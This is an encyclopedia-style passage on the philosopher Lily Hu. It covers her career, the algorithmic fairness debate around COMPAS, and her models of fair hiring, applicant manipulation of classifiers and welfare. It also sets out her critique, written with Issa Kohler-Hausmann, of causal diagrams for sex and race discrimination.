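# Lily Hu: From Applied Mathematics to the Philosophy of Discrimination

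## Education, appointments and the turn to algorithmic fairness

Lily Hu is an assistant professor of philosophy at Yale University who writes about how to recognise and measure discrimination, and what it means to say that a person's race or sex caused how they were treated. She came to those questions from mathematics. Her first papers were on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether decisions that algorithms make or aid treat people and social groups justly, and how to make them do so. In those papers, she and her co-authors built mathematical models of situations such as employers choosing among job applicants. Her later work examines the statistical methods social scientists use to estimate the "causal effect" of race, and what conclusions about injustice those estimates can support. She is also a contributing editor at Boston Review, a political and literary magazine.

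### Career

Hu graduated from Harvard College in 2015 with a degree in mathematics, according to the members' page of MD4SG, a research group she joined as a graduate student. She has also taught school subjects, from physics to Spanish history, in San Francisco, Cambridge and Madrid (Dharmaraj and Pan, *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Lily Hu*, 2018). That interview is the best source for her early years in the field. In autumn 2016 she began a doctorate in applied mathematics at Harvard under Yiling Chen, a computer scientist who studies how people's behaviour shapes the data that algorithms learn from. At the time of the interview Hu was an intern at Microsoft Research in New York, and for 2018–19 she held a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society.

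Hu left Harvard in 2022 with two doctorates. Her dissertations were "Dynamics of Algorithmic Fairness" in applied mathematics and "Causation in the Social World" in philosophy, according to the biography attached to her talk *Equality, Identity, and Causality*. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Lily Hu* entry lists Chen as adviser for the first and the philosopher Ned Hall for the second. She seems to have added the philosophy degree later. In 2018 Dharmaraj and Pan called her a third-year candidate in applied mathematics and didn't mention a second programme, and a paper she co-wrote that August lists the same single affiliation. She probably enrolled in philosophy after that, although the MD4SG page already describes her as dividing her time between philosophy and her work in economics and computer science.

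Hu had her Yale post by the summer of 2022. When she gave the talk *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles on 20 July that year, her hosts introduced her as a Yale speaker. She was still at Yale in April 2026, when she gave the lecture *Racial difference and difference-making* at the University of Massachusetts. Some online biographies are out of date. The *Lily Hu* page of the LPE Project, a site about law and political economy, lists her at Yale in one line and as a Harvard PhD candidate in the next.

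In March 2025 she spent a week at Stanford as a Wasow Visiting Scholar. According to the Stanford Symbolic Systems Program's *Wasow Visiting Scholars in Symbolic Systems* page, the scheme is for people whose research is relevant to two or more of the programme's departments, which suits someone with her two degrees.

### The 2018 interview

Hu told Dharmaraj and Pan that she came to algorithmic fairness by luck. She was two months into graduate school when Donald Trump won the 2016 election. The next day, she sat through a lecture on random matrices in a class on stochastic processes, the mathematics of systems that change at random. Hate crimes were rising, and she could not see the point of studying something she expected never to use. She decided she could not justify continuing graduate school as it was. When she discussed this with her adviser, she learned about a fairly new line of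 research on bias in machine learning. Hu did not name the adviser, who was most likely Chen. She thought the timing helped because the field had just become a matter of public concern, which left room for junior academics to make a difference.

By 2018 Hu was treating algorithms as ways of distributing resources, and she cared more about who ends up with what than about how a program sorts people. Her project at Berkman Klein was to ask which political philosophy a given definition of fairness depends on. Her example was Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, who held that some procedures are fair simply because free individuals consent to them. Hu heard the same idea from computer scientists who argue that anyone who logs on to Facebook has agreed to give up their privacy. Engineers who argue this way usually don't notice that they are taking a side in an old philosophical dispute.

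She therefore thought computer scientists needed political philosophy. "If you want to play chess, you have to learn the rules," she said, and she denied that any solution in this area could be merely technical. In her view, intuition could not answer the question of what people owe each other when they design institutions, so it had to be studied. The chess comparison is limited, because political philosophers, unlike chess players, do not agree on the rules. A programmer who reads Nozick and his critics will still have to choose between them, but she will at least know that she is making a choice.

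When asked where she would be in ten years, Hu said she hoped to be in a university, because neither the work she wanted to do nor the colleagues she wanted to talk to fitted what a corporation does. She said fairness was "in" at companies like Google, but only as a way of avoiding liability. Berkman Klein appealed to her because she expected more help from anthropologists, legal scholars and sociologists than from another machine-learning researcher, and because she did not want to be confined to a traditional department. She also kept wondering whether to go to law school.

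She also described spending most of her working day reading philosophy and fairness papers, sometimes getting angry at one and calling a friend to work out why it was wrong. At the time, she was focused on papers about causality and "counterfactual fairness", roughly the idea that a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. She discusses this literature in her later philosophical work.

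### The field in 2016 and since

The field began with an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts and parole authorities in many US states use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. COMPAS works from answers to a questionnaire and does not take race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was nevertheless unfair to black defendants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry recounts, black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled future criminals. Defenders of the tool argued that a given score meant the same thing for everybody, because black and white defendants with equal scores reoffended at equal rates. Both sides had their facts right but were using different measures of fairness.

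Researchers have since defined many such measures, and a few recur throughout Hu's work. Statistical parity requires each group's share of those selected to match its share of the population or applicant pool, so if women make up 40% of applicants, they make up 40% of hires. Risk scores are calibrated within groups if, among people in each group with the same score, the predicted outcome occurs at the rate the score gives. For example, 60% of black defendants with a score of 0.6 reoffend, and so do 60% of white defendants with that score. The defence of COMPAS needed only the weaker claim that the two percentages are equal. ProPublica's complaint was about error rates, above all the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged as risky.

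Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in the respects relevant to a decision be treated similarly. In a talk covered in Harvard Magazine's *Ethics and the dawn of decision-making machines* (2018), the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork explained why this is harder to achieve than fairness between groups. She pointed out that every yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, draws a line, and that close to the line there will always be two people from different groups who are alike in almost every way but get different decisions.

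Soon after the ProPublica article, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute could not both have what they wanted. To see the problem, suppose a tool gives each person in two groups either a high or a low score. In both groups, 60% of people with high scores and 20% of those with low scores reoffend, so the scores are calibrated. The groups differ only in how many people receive each score.

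| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| High score | 50 | 25 |
| Low score | 50 | 75 |
| People who reoffend | 40 | 30 |
| False positives, among those who do not reoffend | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a high score as a harmless person in group B, though nobody has tampered with the scores. Statistical parity fails too, since group A is half of the people and two thirds of the high scores. Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Write *p* for the share of a group that reoffends, *v* for the share of high scorers who do, and *m* for the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Counting heads then gives

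$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless *v* is 1, meaning the tool never raises a false alarm. If a low score must also mean the same thing in both groups, only perfect prediction can meet all the criteria. Real tools are imperfect and groups usually differ in *p*, often because of past injustice, so somebody has to decide which criterion to give up.

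Other researchers hoped to go beyond the statistics by asking what produces the differences between groups. They borrowed the causal diagram, in which points stand for variables and arrows show the direct causal influence of one variable on another. In a diagram of a lending decision, one arrow might run from race to neighbourhood and another from neighbourhood to the loan. The researcher then asks which paths from race to the loan amount to discrimination.

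The impossibility result still stands, but by 2025 the debate had shifted to what it shows about fairness. Ben Green and Hu had objected as early as 2018 that a conflict between statistical measures does not make fairness impossible, and that to think so is "mistaking the map for the territory". The philosopher Brian Hedden considered eleven proposed statistical criteria in 2021 and concluded that only calibration within groups is necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. Hu disputed this conclusion in 2025. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King instead hold that fairness means caring equally about each group, and they look at how a tool trades false positives against false negatives. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone object to models that work worse for disadvantaged people when the makers could have improved them without unreasonably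 burdening everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says the debate has "a hole at its very center" because scholars have not said what they take fairness to require, and so talk past each other. Hu made a similar point to computer scientists in 2018.

### Mechanism Design for Social Good

Hu worked her way into this field alongside other researchers. In autumn 2016, two doctoral students, Rediet Abebe of Cornell and Kira Goldner of the University of Washington, started a reading group called Mechanism Design for Social Good (MD4SG). Its twelve members came from several universities and included Hu, as well as Kleinberg and Raghavan, who both worked on the impossibility proofs.

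Mechanism design is a branch of game theory that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. Abebe and Goldner (2018), in *Mechanism Design for Social Good*, give public housing as an example. One standard method puts applicants in a random order and lets each choose from what is left. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, but the method fails a natural test of fairness. An older scheme passes that test, but applicants can gain by lying. Abebe and Goldner describe hiring in similar terms. An employer acts as a classifier, a rule that sorts people into categories such as "hire" and "not hire", and applicants decide whether to go to college partly by looking at how employers sort. They cite a model by Hu and Chen as work of this kind. The schedule on MD4SG's *Original Reading Group* page lists Hu's presentation of the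 model on 16 October 2017 and, two weeks later, a talk by the economist Glenn Loury, whose earlier work on affirmative action deals with the same problem.

The reading group ended in spring 2018, and the initiative around it grew to nearly 2,000 participants in 50 countries, by MD4SG's count, before becoming an organisation called EAAMO. *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects* (2026) criticises Abebe and Goldner's agenda, its worked example of ideology in technical research, for trying to reduce discrimination within the existing labour market and for treating housing waiting lists as an optimisation problem. The criticism is fair to their methods but less fair to Abebe and Goldner themselves, who warned that allocation tools do nothing about the shortage of housing and can deepen inequality. Hu voiced a similar worry about her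 own discipline in 2018, when she told Harvard Magazine that her paper with Chen was meant to fight the belief "that everything is fundamentally an optimization problem".

### Embedded EthiCS

Hu's other early collaboration was about teaching. In autumn 2015 Barbara Grosz, who had worked on artificial intelligence since 1973, introduced a Harvard course on the design of intelligent systems and its ethical problems. A year later more than 140 students applied for 25 places. Grosz wanted her colleagues to include ethics in their own courses, but most of them felt unqualified to teach it. She and Alison Simmons, the chair of the philosophy department, therefore arranged for philosophers to teach it in those courses, in a programme they named Embedded EthiCS.

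*Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018), which Hu co-authored, explains the reasoning behind the programme. Even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it once absorbed in a technical task. A separate ethics course would not cure that, because the lapse happens during the technical work, so the programme aimed to make ethical reasoning a habit in that work. A doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy worked with the professor of a computing course to pick a topic from the syllabus that raised a moral question. The philosopher then taught one or two class sessions on it and set an assignment. The professor was supposed to attend and to count the assignment towards the grade, however slightly, so that students would not treat the session as optional. Fourteen courses took part between spring 2017 and spring 2018.

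In the session for the introductory machine-learning course, for example, students considered an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business rationale but produced results that tracked applicants' race because of past injustice. This is perhaps not discrimination on an anti-classification theory, which objects to sorting people by race, but it may well be on an anti-subordination theory, which objects to practices that keep a disadvantaged group down. The class then applied the distinction to COMPAS and the impossibility result, and for homework each student had to design a fair hiring algorithm and defend it. Hu and Chen were modelling much the same problem at the time.

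In the surveys that Grosz and colleagues report, at least 80% of respondents in every course found the session interesting. The share who thought it had helped them think more clearly about the moral issues was lower, at 60% in the introductory course on artificial intelligence, though it was above 90% in some other courses. The surveys did not measure whether students went on to build better software, and Grosz and colleagues said that they still needed a way to measure effects over years. A student who later took one of the sessions wrote in The Harvard Crimson that she had learned she would be responsible for harm her algorithm caused but had "never learned how to actually prevent the harm". Matthew Kopec, who directs the programme, says in Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) that computer science professors now ask for more sessions than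 his staff can teach, and that Stanford, Toronto and other universities have started programmes with Harvard's help.

Hu co-wrote the paper and was also the teaching fellow for the course on artificial intelligence and ethics that Grosz taught with the philosopher Jeffrey Behrends. The Berkman Klein Center's *Embedded EthiCS* (2019) notice lists her among the programme's collaborators. She wanted students to learn more than a list of ethical topics to watch for. She told Harvard Magazine that building a technology and deciding how to use it are "themselves political actions", and she rejected the idea that technologies are neutral instruments that sometimes do good and sometimes harm. She also thought that designers could not set ethical questions aside, because every step of a design involves a judgement about values.

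## Mathematical models of hiring, manipulation and welfare, 2017–2020

In a 2018 summary of her thesis project, Hu remarked that people constantly argue about the ethics of AI but rarely about the ethics built into individual systems. She wrote that nearly all of these systems are "act utilitarians", meaning that they treat whichever action maximises expected utility as the right one. That seemed harmless while the systems only solved technical problems, but once organisations used them to sift job applicants or score defendants, maximising predictive accuracy deepened racial and gender inequality.

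Hu asked how to fit the demands of justice into systems that still maximise utility, using models that resemble a changing society. Most researchers in the field began with a general definition of fairness and constrained an algorithm to satisfy it. She thought this ignored too much, because hiring and parole have different histories and raise different obligations. An algorithm also rarely controls the whole process by which people get jobs or loans, so she wanted to model its "whole system of use", including what people do before it assesses them and what happens to them afterwards.

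Hu and her co-authors published three main models between 2017 and 2020. All three are stylised, and apart from one experiment on census data, the results are mathematical proofs from the models' assumptions.

### A labour market in two stages

Hu built the first model with Chen. *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) was an early version presented at a workshop, and *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) was the full published version. The model starts from the theory of statistical discrimination, which the economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow proposed in the 1970s. In this theory, an employer cannot see how able an applicant is, so it guesses partly from her group. If it expects less of one group, it holds that group to a higher standard. Members of that group see that they gain less from education, so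 they get less of it, and the employer's low expectation comes true. This can happen even if the groups start out identical.

Hu and Chen objected to individual fairness, the remedy of ignoring group membership and treating applicants with equal education alike. They argued that it treats a person's education as fixed, when it is a choice that depends on how hard education is for that person to get.

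In their model, two groups called B and W have the same distribution of ability but different reputations. A group's reputation is the share of all its members who have recently done good work in skilled jobs. Before looking for work, each person decides how much to invest in education. The cost rises with the amount of education and falls with the person's ability and group reputation, so the same education costs more for an equally able person from the less reputable group. Education makes people in either group more likely to be qualified.

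Workers then enter a temporary labour market, which represents internships and trainee posts. Firms see each applicant's education and group, and set a minimum level of education. An applicant gets exactly that much education if it costs her no more than the skilled wage, and otherwise gets none. Those hired choose whether to work hard, which takes more effort for unqualified workers.

Workers later move to a permanent market, where firms look at track records instead. Firms hire anyone whose share of good results is close to what steady effort would produce, with an allowance for bad luck that shrinks as the record grows. Each worker's results also count toward her group's reputation, which affects the cost of education for the group's next cohort.

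Hu and Chen imposed statistical parity in the temporary market only. In the permanent market, firms hire as they like.

An invented example shows what happens without the rule. Suppose the groups are equally large, ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the skilled wage is 50. Meeting the firms' standard costs a W worker 100 minus her ability, and costs a B worker twice that. If everyone faces the same standard, meeting it is worthwhile for W workers with ability of at least 50 and B workers with ability of at least 75. Firms therefore hire half of group W and a quarter of group B, even though they treat workers with the same education alike. Few B workers get the chance to do good work in skilled jobs, so the group's reputation stays low and the next cohort faces the same high costs.

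Now suppose firms hire the same number of people under statistical parity. They take 37.5% of each group, which means asking for less education from B workers and more from W workers. In both groups, the people who get in are those with ability above 62.5. The hired workers are equally able, but those from group B have less education and are therefore less often qualified. Hu and Chen proved that this leads to a smaller difference in results. If *γ* is the share of a group's hired workers who are qualified and *g* is the share who do good work in the next period, then

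$$|g_W - g_B| = |\varepsilon|\,|\gamma_W - \gamma_B|, \qquad |\varepsilon| < 1$$

Here *ε* is the difference between a qualified and an unqualified worker's chance of doing well. It is below 1 because qualified workers sometimes fail and unqualified ones sometimes succeed. A smaller gap in results narrows the gap in reputation, which narrows the gap in education costs and then in qualifications. Once the reputations are equal, firms that apply a single standard hire equal shares of both groups. The parity rule can then lapse, because firms would hire in the same proportions without it.

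The proof also works only if a gap in reputation never produces a larger gap in qualifications. Hu and Chen state this condition without deriving it from the cost of education, and it could fail if that cost drops very steeply as reputation rises.

They also argued that the outcome of their rule Pareto-dominates those of group-blind hiring and statistical discrimination, meaning that the rule leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. This holds when firms in the permanent market want more skilled workers than they can find, so that the wage stays at its maximum and extra B workers neither displace anyone nor push wages down. In the example, B workers with ability between 62.5 and 75 gain. W workers with ability between 50 and 62.5 no longer get in, but Hu and Chen argued that they lose nothing because firms would not have hired them in the permanent market anyway.

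That last step is weak because those W workers would have earned the skilled wage in the temporary market, and a person who misses a paid traineeship loses something even if it would have led nowhere. Hu and Chen later became more cautious about the result. They stated it without conditions in the 2017 abstract and added "under particular market conditions" in the 2018 version.

### Questions from the reading group

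In *Bias and Diversity II*, the notes of her October talk to the MD4SG reading group, Hu (2017) drew from the model the simple advice that firms should use affirmative action when hiring newcomers and hire experienced workers as they wish. One questioner said that affirmative action usually considers each applicant as a whole, while her rule was closer to a quota. Hu replied that many existing policies arguably rest on an informal quota that is not strictly legal, since the demographic make-up of some colleges' admissions often stays near the same percentages. Even if she was right about the colleges, this does not show that a firm could lawfully adopt her rule.

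Another questioner asked about subsidising education so that hiring could be group-blind. Hu had not compared the two policies. She accepted that her rule put the whole burden on firms hiring for entry-level posts, and suggested that future work might spread it more widely. She added that the US government already lowers the cost of early investment through programmes like Head Start, which serves young children from poor families.

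Somebody also wondered whether pressure towards parity would be enough without a strict requirement. Hu had not worked this out either, but in many related models a group can recover from a small gap in reputation, though not a large one, without a strict rule. She conceded that the path to the fair outcome might violate every popular definition of fairness and would involve losses: "we do pay a price for eventual fairness."

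Her case for intervening so early in a career came from Glenn Loury's distinction between reward bias and development bias. Reward bias is discrimination against people in a transaction, such as paying them less for the same work. Development bias is discrimination that denies them the chance to acquire skills. Loury considers development bias the larger source of racial inequality. If he is right, an employer can judge every application impartially and still perpetuate that inequality.

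The 2026 criticism that Abebe and Goldner leave the existing labour market in place also applies to this model. Firms still sort workers into skilled and unskilled jobs, and most people in the example above stay unskilled. Hu and Chen changed who gets the good jobs but not the difference between good and bad jobs.

### When applicants game the classifier

In the hiring model, education makes people better at their jobs, but many of the things people do to improve an application don't. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied what happens when some groups can do these things more easily than others. Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan were at Microsoft Research, where Hu was an intern that year.

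Strategic manipulation means changing one's observable features to get a better decision from a classifier. The paper's example is coaching for the SAT, a US college admissions test, on the assumption that coaching raises scores without preparing anyone better for college. Moritz Hardt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a decision-maker who knows the cost of manipulation can allow for it and lose almost no accuracy. If every applicant can gain ten points through coaching, a college can raise its cutoff by ten points. But this works only if everyone faces the same costs. Hu and colleagues therefore modeled a case in which manipulation costs more for a disadvantaged group B than for an advantaged group A.

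The decision-maker moves first and publishes one threshold for everybody. Applicants then decide whether to pay to reach it. A positive decision is worth 1, so nobody will spend more than that. Write *c* for a group's cost function, so that moving from score *x* to score *y* costs *c*(*y*) − *c*(*x*), and write *τ* for the true score at which its members count as qualified. The threshold that sorts group *m* perfectly is the highest score that a person exactly at the cutoff would pay to reach:

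$$\sigma_m = c_m^{-1}\big(c_m(\tau_m) + 1\big)$$

For example, suppose the costs are 5*x* for group A and 10*x* for group B, and the true cutoff is 0.6 for both. An A applicant is willing to raise her score by up to 0.2, and a B applicant by up to 0.1. The perfect threshold is then 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, so no single threshold is perfect for both groups.

| Published threshold | True score needed in A | True score needed in B | Unqualified A applicants admitted | Qualified B applicants rejected |
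|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.60 | none |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | none | 0.60 to 0.70 |

A rational decision-maker keeps the threshold between 0.7 and 0.8, because going outside that range only adds mistakes. Every mistake within the range either favours group A, by admitting an unqualified applicant, or harms group B, by rejecting a qualified one. In the example, if scores are evenly spread, the groups are the same size and both kinds of mistake count equally, the total number of mistakes is the same at every threshold in the range, so the decision-maker has no reason to prefer one over another. Hu and colleagues showed that it does have a preference when costs are curved, provided scores are still evenly spread and the two groups' costs are in proportion. If each extra point costs applicants less than the one before,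 the decision-maker picks the threshold that makes no mistakes about group B. If each costs more, it picks the one that makes no mistakes about group A.

The one-sided mistakes also appear when applicants can manipulate several features, if costs are linear. They depend on the decision-maker using the same rule for both groups. A decision-maker with a separate threshold for each group would make no mistakes, but Hu and colleagues ruled this out because decision-makers can rarely treat people differently by group, especially where the law protects the characteristic. Smitha Milli and colleagues, working independently on a somewhat different model, also found that strict thresholds place a greater burden on the disadvantaged group.

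Since the trouble comes from unequal costs, a decision-maker might offer to pay part of group B's. Hu and colleagues proved that this can leave both groups worse off. In their main example, the true cutoffs are 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, and the cost functions are

$$c_A(x) = 8\sqrt{x} + x, \qquad c_B(x) = 12\sqrt{x}$$

Without a subsidy, the decision-maker sets a threshold of about 0.398. This threshold sorts group B perfectly but admits unqualified A applicants with true scores between 0.272 and 0.4. If the decision-maker can offer a subsidy, it does best by paying about 44% of B's costs and raising the threshold to about 0.546. It then sorts group A perfectly but rejects qualified B applicants with true scores between 0.3 and 0.348.

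Group A loses its undeserved admissions, and its members who still have to manipulate their scores spend more. Some applicants from group B lose places they deserved, and for the others the higher threshold costs more than the subsidy saves. A group B applicant with a true score of 0.35 would have spent about 0.47 without the subsidy and now spends about 0.99, almost as much as admission is worth to her. Only the decision-maker gains. The subsidy makes the groups' costs more alike, so a strict threshold produces fewer mistakes than before, and the decision-maker raises the threshold in response.

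Hu and colleagues did not claim that subsidies always backfire, and they noted that a conscientious decision-maker could prevent the harm by leaving its decisions unchanged when it introduces a subsidy. The result also does not count against the proposal from Hu's 2017 audience to subsidise education, because that money would make people more qualified, while the subsidies in the model only raise their scores.

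### Fairness constraints and welfare

Researchers usually measured the cost of a fairness rule by the accuracy or profit that the decision-maker gave up. In their other joint project, Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, asked what the people being classified gain and lose. They borrowed a standard problem from welfare economics, in which a planner distributes a good so as to maximise

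$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

where *u* is a person's utility and *w* is the weight that society gives it. Utilitarians in Jeremy Bentham's tradition give everyone the same weight, while a planner who follows John Rawls gives all the weight to whoever is worst off. Hu and Chen worked backwards. They took a classifier's decisions as given and looked for the weights that would make those decisions the planner's best choice.

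Suppose two loan applicants have the same score, and a loan would benefit the poorer one by 10 units and the richer one by 2. The classifier treats them equally. For a planner to do the same, they would have to count each unit of the richer applicant's benefit five times as heavily as the poorer applicant's. The lender need not believe in this weighting, but anyone who defends its decisions as good for society is committed to it. The weights are hard to determine because they depend on how much a loan benefits each person, which the analyst has to assume or measure.

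In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) asked whether stricter fairness rules help the groups they are meant to protect. Such a rule usually sets a tolerance, *ε*, for the difference between two groups on some measure, so a smaller *ε* is stricter. Hu and Chen studied a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a straight boundary between the people it accepts and those it rejects. Their rule limited the covariance between a person's group and her position relative to the boundary, which researchers use as a tractable substitute for other fairness measures. They defined a group's welfare as the share of its members who get a positive decision. Each person in the model has a group label, 0 or 1, and Hu asked what such a label stands for only in later work.

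As the rule tightens, the boundary moves gradually, but decisions change only when it crosses someone. Between crossings, the classifier fits the data less well and nobody's decision improves. Each crossing changes one person's decision, and Hu and Chen worked out when it changes from acceptance to rejection. Such a rejection makes that person's group and the decision-maker worse off without helping the other group. Several of these changes can reduce acceptances in both groups. Always preferring the stricter rule therefore sometimes means choosing a Pareto-dominated outcome.

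A decision-maker can narrow a gap between two groups by treating both worse. If a lender accepts 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from the other, the gap is 20 points. Cutting those numbers to 45 and 38 reduces the gap to 7 points, but 17 people lose a loan and nobody gains one.

Hu and Chen tested the analysis by comparing women and men in the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers commonly use to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The fairness rule affected the classifier only when the tolerance was below about 0.175. As they lowered the tolerance from there towards zero, the classifier's loss rose steadily, but the welfare of the two groups went up and down. Some stricter settings were worse for both women and men than looser ones. The experiment shows that the effect can arise with real data, but it does not show that anyone was harmed, because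 a positive prediction in this dataset is only a guess that someone has a high income.

In the final version, published at a conference in Barcelona, Hu and Chen (2020) said their results cast doubt on parity constraints "as a means to ensure fairness and justice". This conclusion is fair for constraints meant to help a disadvantaged group. It has less force against someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself and would accept some loss to reduce it. In the 2019 version, Hu and Chen acknowledge that utility leaves out reasons of this kind.

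Hu and Chen's measure of group welfare also treats every positive decision as equally beneficial. *Protecting the Protected Group*, a 2021 conference paper, drops that assumption, because a borrower who can get credit elsewhere gains less from a loan than one who cannot. It confirms that a fairness constraint can leave the disadvantaged group worse off, and attributes the harm to a mismatch between the constraint and what people want from the decision.

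## What a racial or sex group is: the work with Issa Kohler-Hausmann

While working with Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist at Yale, Hu first asked what the group labels in her models stood for. Their answer led them to doubt that statistics alone could show whether someone had discriminated. In their first joint paper, from 2020, Hu listed herself as a doctoral candidate in both applied mathematics and philosophy.

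### Kohler-Hausmann's earlier critique

Kohler-Hausmann had already criticised the usual test for racial discrimination. Courts and social scientists generally ask whether, say, a police officer would have treated someone differently if that person's race had been different and everything else the same. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), she illustrated the test with a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Social scientists do something similar in audit studies, for example by sending employers matching applications under names that sound black or white.

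Kohler-Hausmann objected that the test rests on a mistake about what race is. She thought audit studies got around the common practical objection that nobody can change a person's race. The test treats race as a set of signs, such as skin colour or a name, which an experimenter can swap while the person stays the same. On the constructivist view, which she holds, those signs matter only because slavery, colonisation, segregation and other practices made them marks of status. Swapping the sign can therefore change what the person's other traits mean to whoever is judging them.

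Kohler-Hausmann also argued that discrimination is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and judges an act, as "brutality" does. To call a decision discriminatory, one has to know how a society ranks its groups and have a view about which uses of that ranking are unfair. She did not reject audit studies, but she thought they are convincing because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response, not because they isolate the effect of race.

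### The Berkeley admissions example

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) used a well-known case from the 1970s to examine the use of causal diagrams in fairness research. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school but 35% of the women. Within departments, the gap vanished, and women sometimes did slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

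An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a university has only two departments, and each treats men and women alike. Mathematics admits 50% of applicants of either sex, and history admits 30%. If 70% of the men and 25% of the women apply to mathematics, and the rest apply to history, the university admits 44% of the men and 35% of the women.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop causal diagrams, draws the case with three arrows. One runs from sex to department choice, another from department choice to admission, and a third straight from sex to admission. If *S* is sex, *D* is department and *A* is admission, the diagram amounts to two equations:

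$$D = f(S), \qquad A = g(S, D)$$

The first means that people's choice of department depends on their sex. The second means that the decision may depend on both their sex and department.

The direct effect of sex is its influence on admission apart from department choice. To find it for the mathematics department, a researcher imagines that everyone applies there and compares the admission rate if every form said "female" with the rate if every form said "male". A researcher can also let people apply where they like and change only the sex on the form. The indirect effect is the influence of sex through department choice, so the researcher keeps the sex on the form fixed and changes where people apply. In the invented example, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect accounts for all nine points of the gap.

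Pearl reads the direct effect as intentional discrimination, so he would say the two invented departments did not discriminate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann thought this was at best an incomplete account of US employment law, but their main objection was to the diagram. Separating the two effects requires modularity, the assumption that one can change each causal mechanism in a model without altering the others. A researcher who replaces *f* to change where women apply has to assume that *g* stays the same and that admissions staff respond to the word "female" exactly as before.

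### Causes and parts

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann denied that this assumption holds for sex. A cause comes before its effect and exists separately from it, as when someone throws a rock and then a window breaks. In a constitutive relation, one thing is part of what another thing is. For example, hydrogen and oxygen atoms bonded together are a water molecule, rather than the cause of one, and without one of its hydrogen atoms it would no longer be water.

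Their main analogy is with Catholicism. Suppose a researcher draws arrows between "Catholic", Sunday Mass and belief in papal infallibility, and then replaces Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue. Under modularity, "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and have all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass or doubt the pope. But they argue that if all Catholics replaced Mass with synagogue services, their religion would be a different one, and nobody could assume that belonging to it would affect people's lives as being Catholic does today.

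They argue that sex, as a social status, works the same way. More men than women apply to mathematics departments, and people associate the subject with men. On their view, these facts are part of what it currently means to be a man or a woman. As they put it, "math is a male-y thing". If these facts changed, admissions staff would understand the word "female" differently. The diagram therefore cannot isolate the effect of "sex on its own", because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is.

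To show why this matters morally, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because her childhood bully had them. Her decision is irrational and perhaps wrong, but it is not like sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. That would change if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them differently in many other ways. The direct effect is therefore so objectionable because of the patterns that Pearl counts as indirect effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that there is little moral reason to separate the two. They also find it unclear why anyone who wants to know whether Berkeley treats women fairly should ask how it would treat them in a world where as many women as men applied to mathematics.

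The earlobe example shows that the wrong of discrimination depends on social circumstances, but not that those circumstances are part of sex. A match needs oxygen to light, but the oxygen is not part of the match, and striking the match is still a cause of the flame. A critic could likewise say that sex is a trait, and that rejecting people for it is especially wrong in a society like this one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann left a full defence of constructivism to others.

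Hu and Kohler-Hausmann proposed using constitutive diagrams, rather than causal diagrams alone, to show the practices, beliefs and relations that make up a category. Researchers could then ask how the meaning of a group would change if one of those elements changed, and argue about which ways of acting on the category are wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann only outlined this approach, without settling how to decide which features belong in a diagram. They also acknowledged that judging an admissions process would require a moral theory as well.

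### Race, policing and social science

Hu applied similar doubts to a public controversy in her Boston Review essay *Race, Policing, and the Limits of Social Science* (2021). The essay begins with a 2016 study by the Harvard economist Roland Fryer, who found that police were more likely to use non-lethal force against black people than against white people in similar situations, but no more likely to shoot them. He suggested that movements such as Black Lives Matter should perhaps look for solutions within their own communities.

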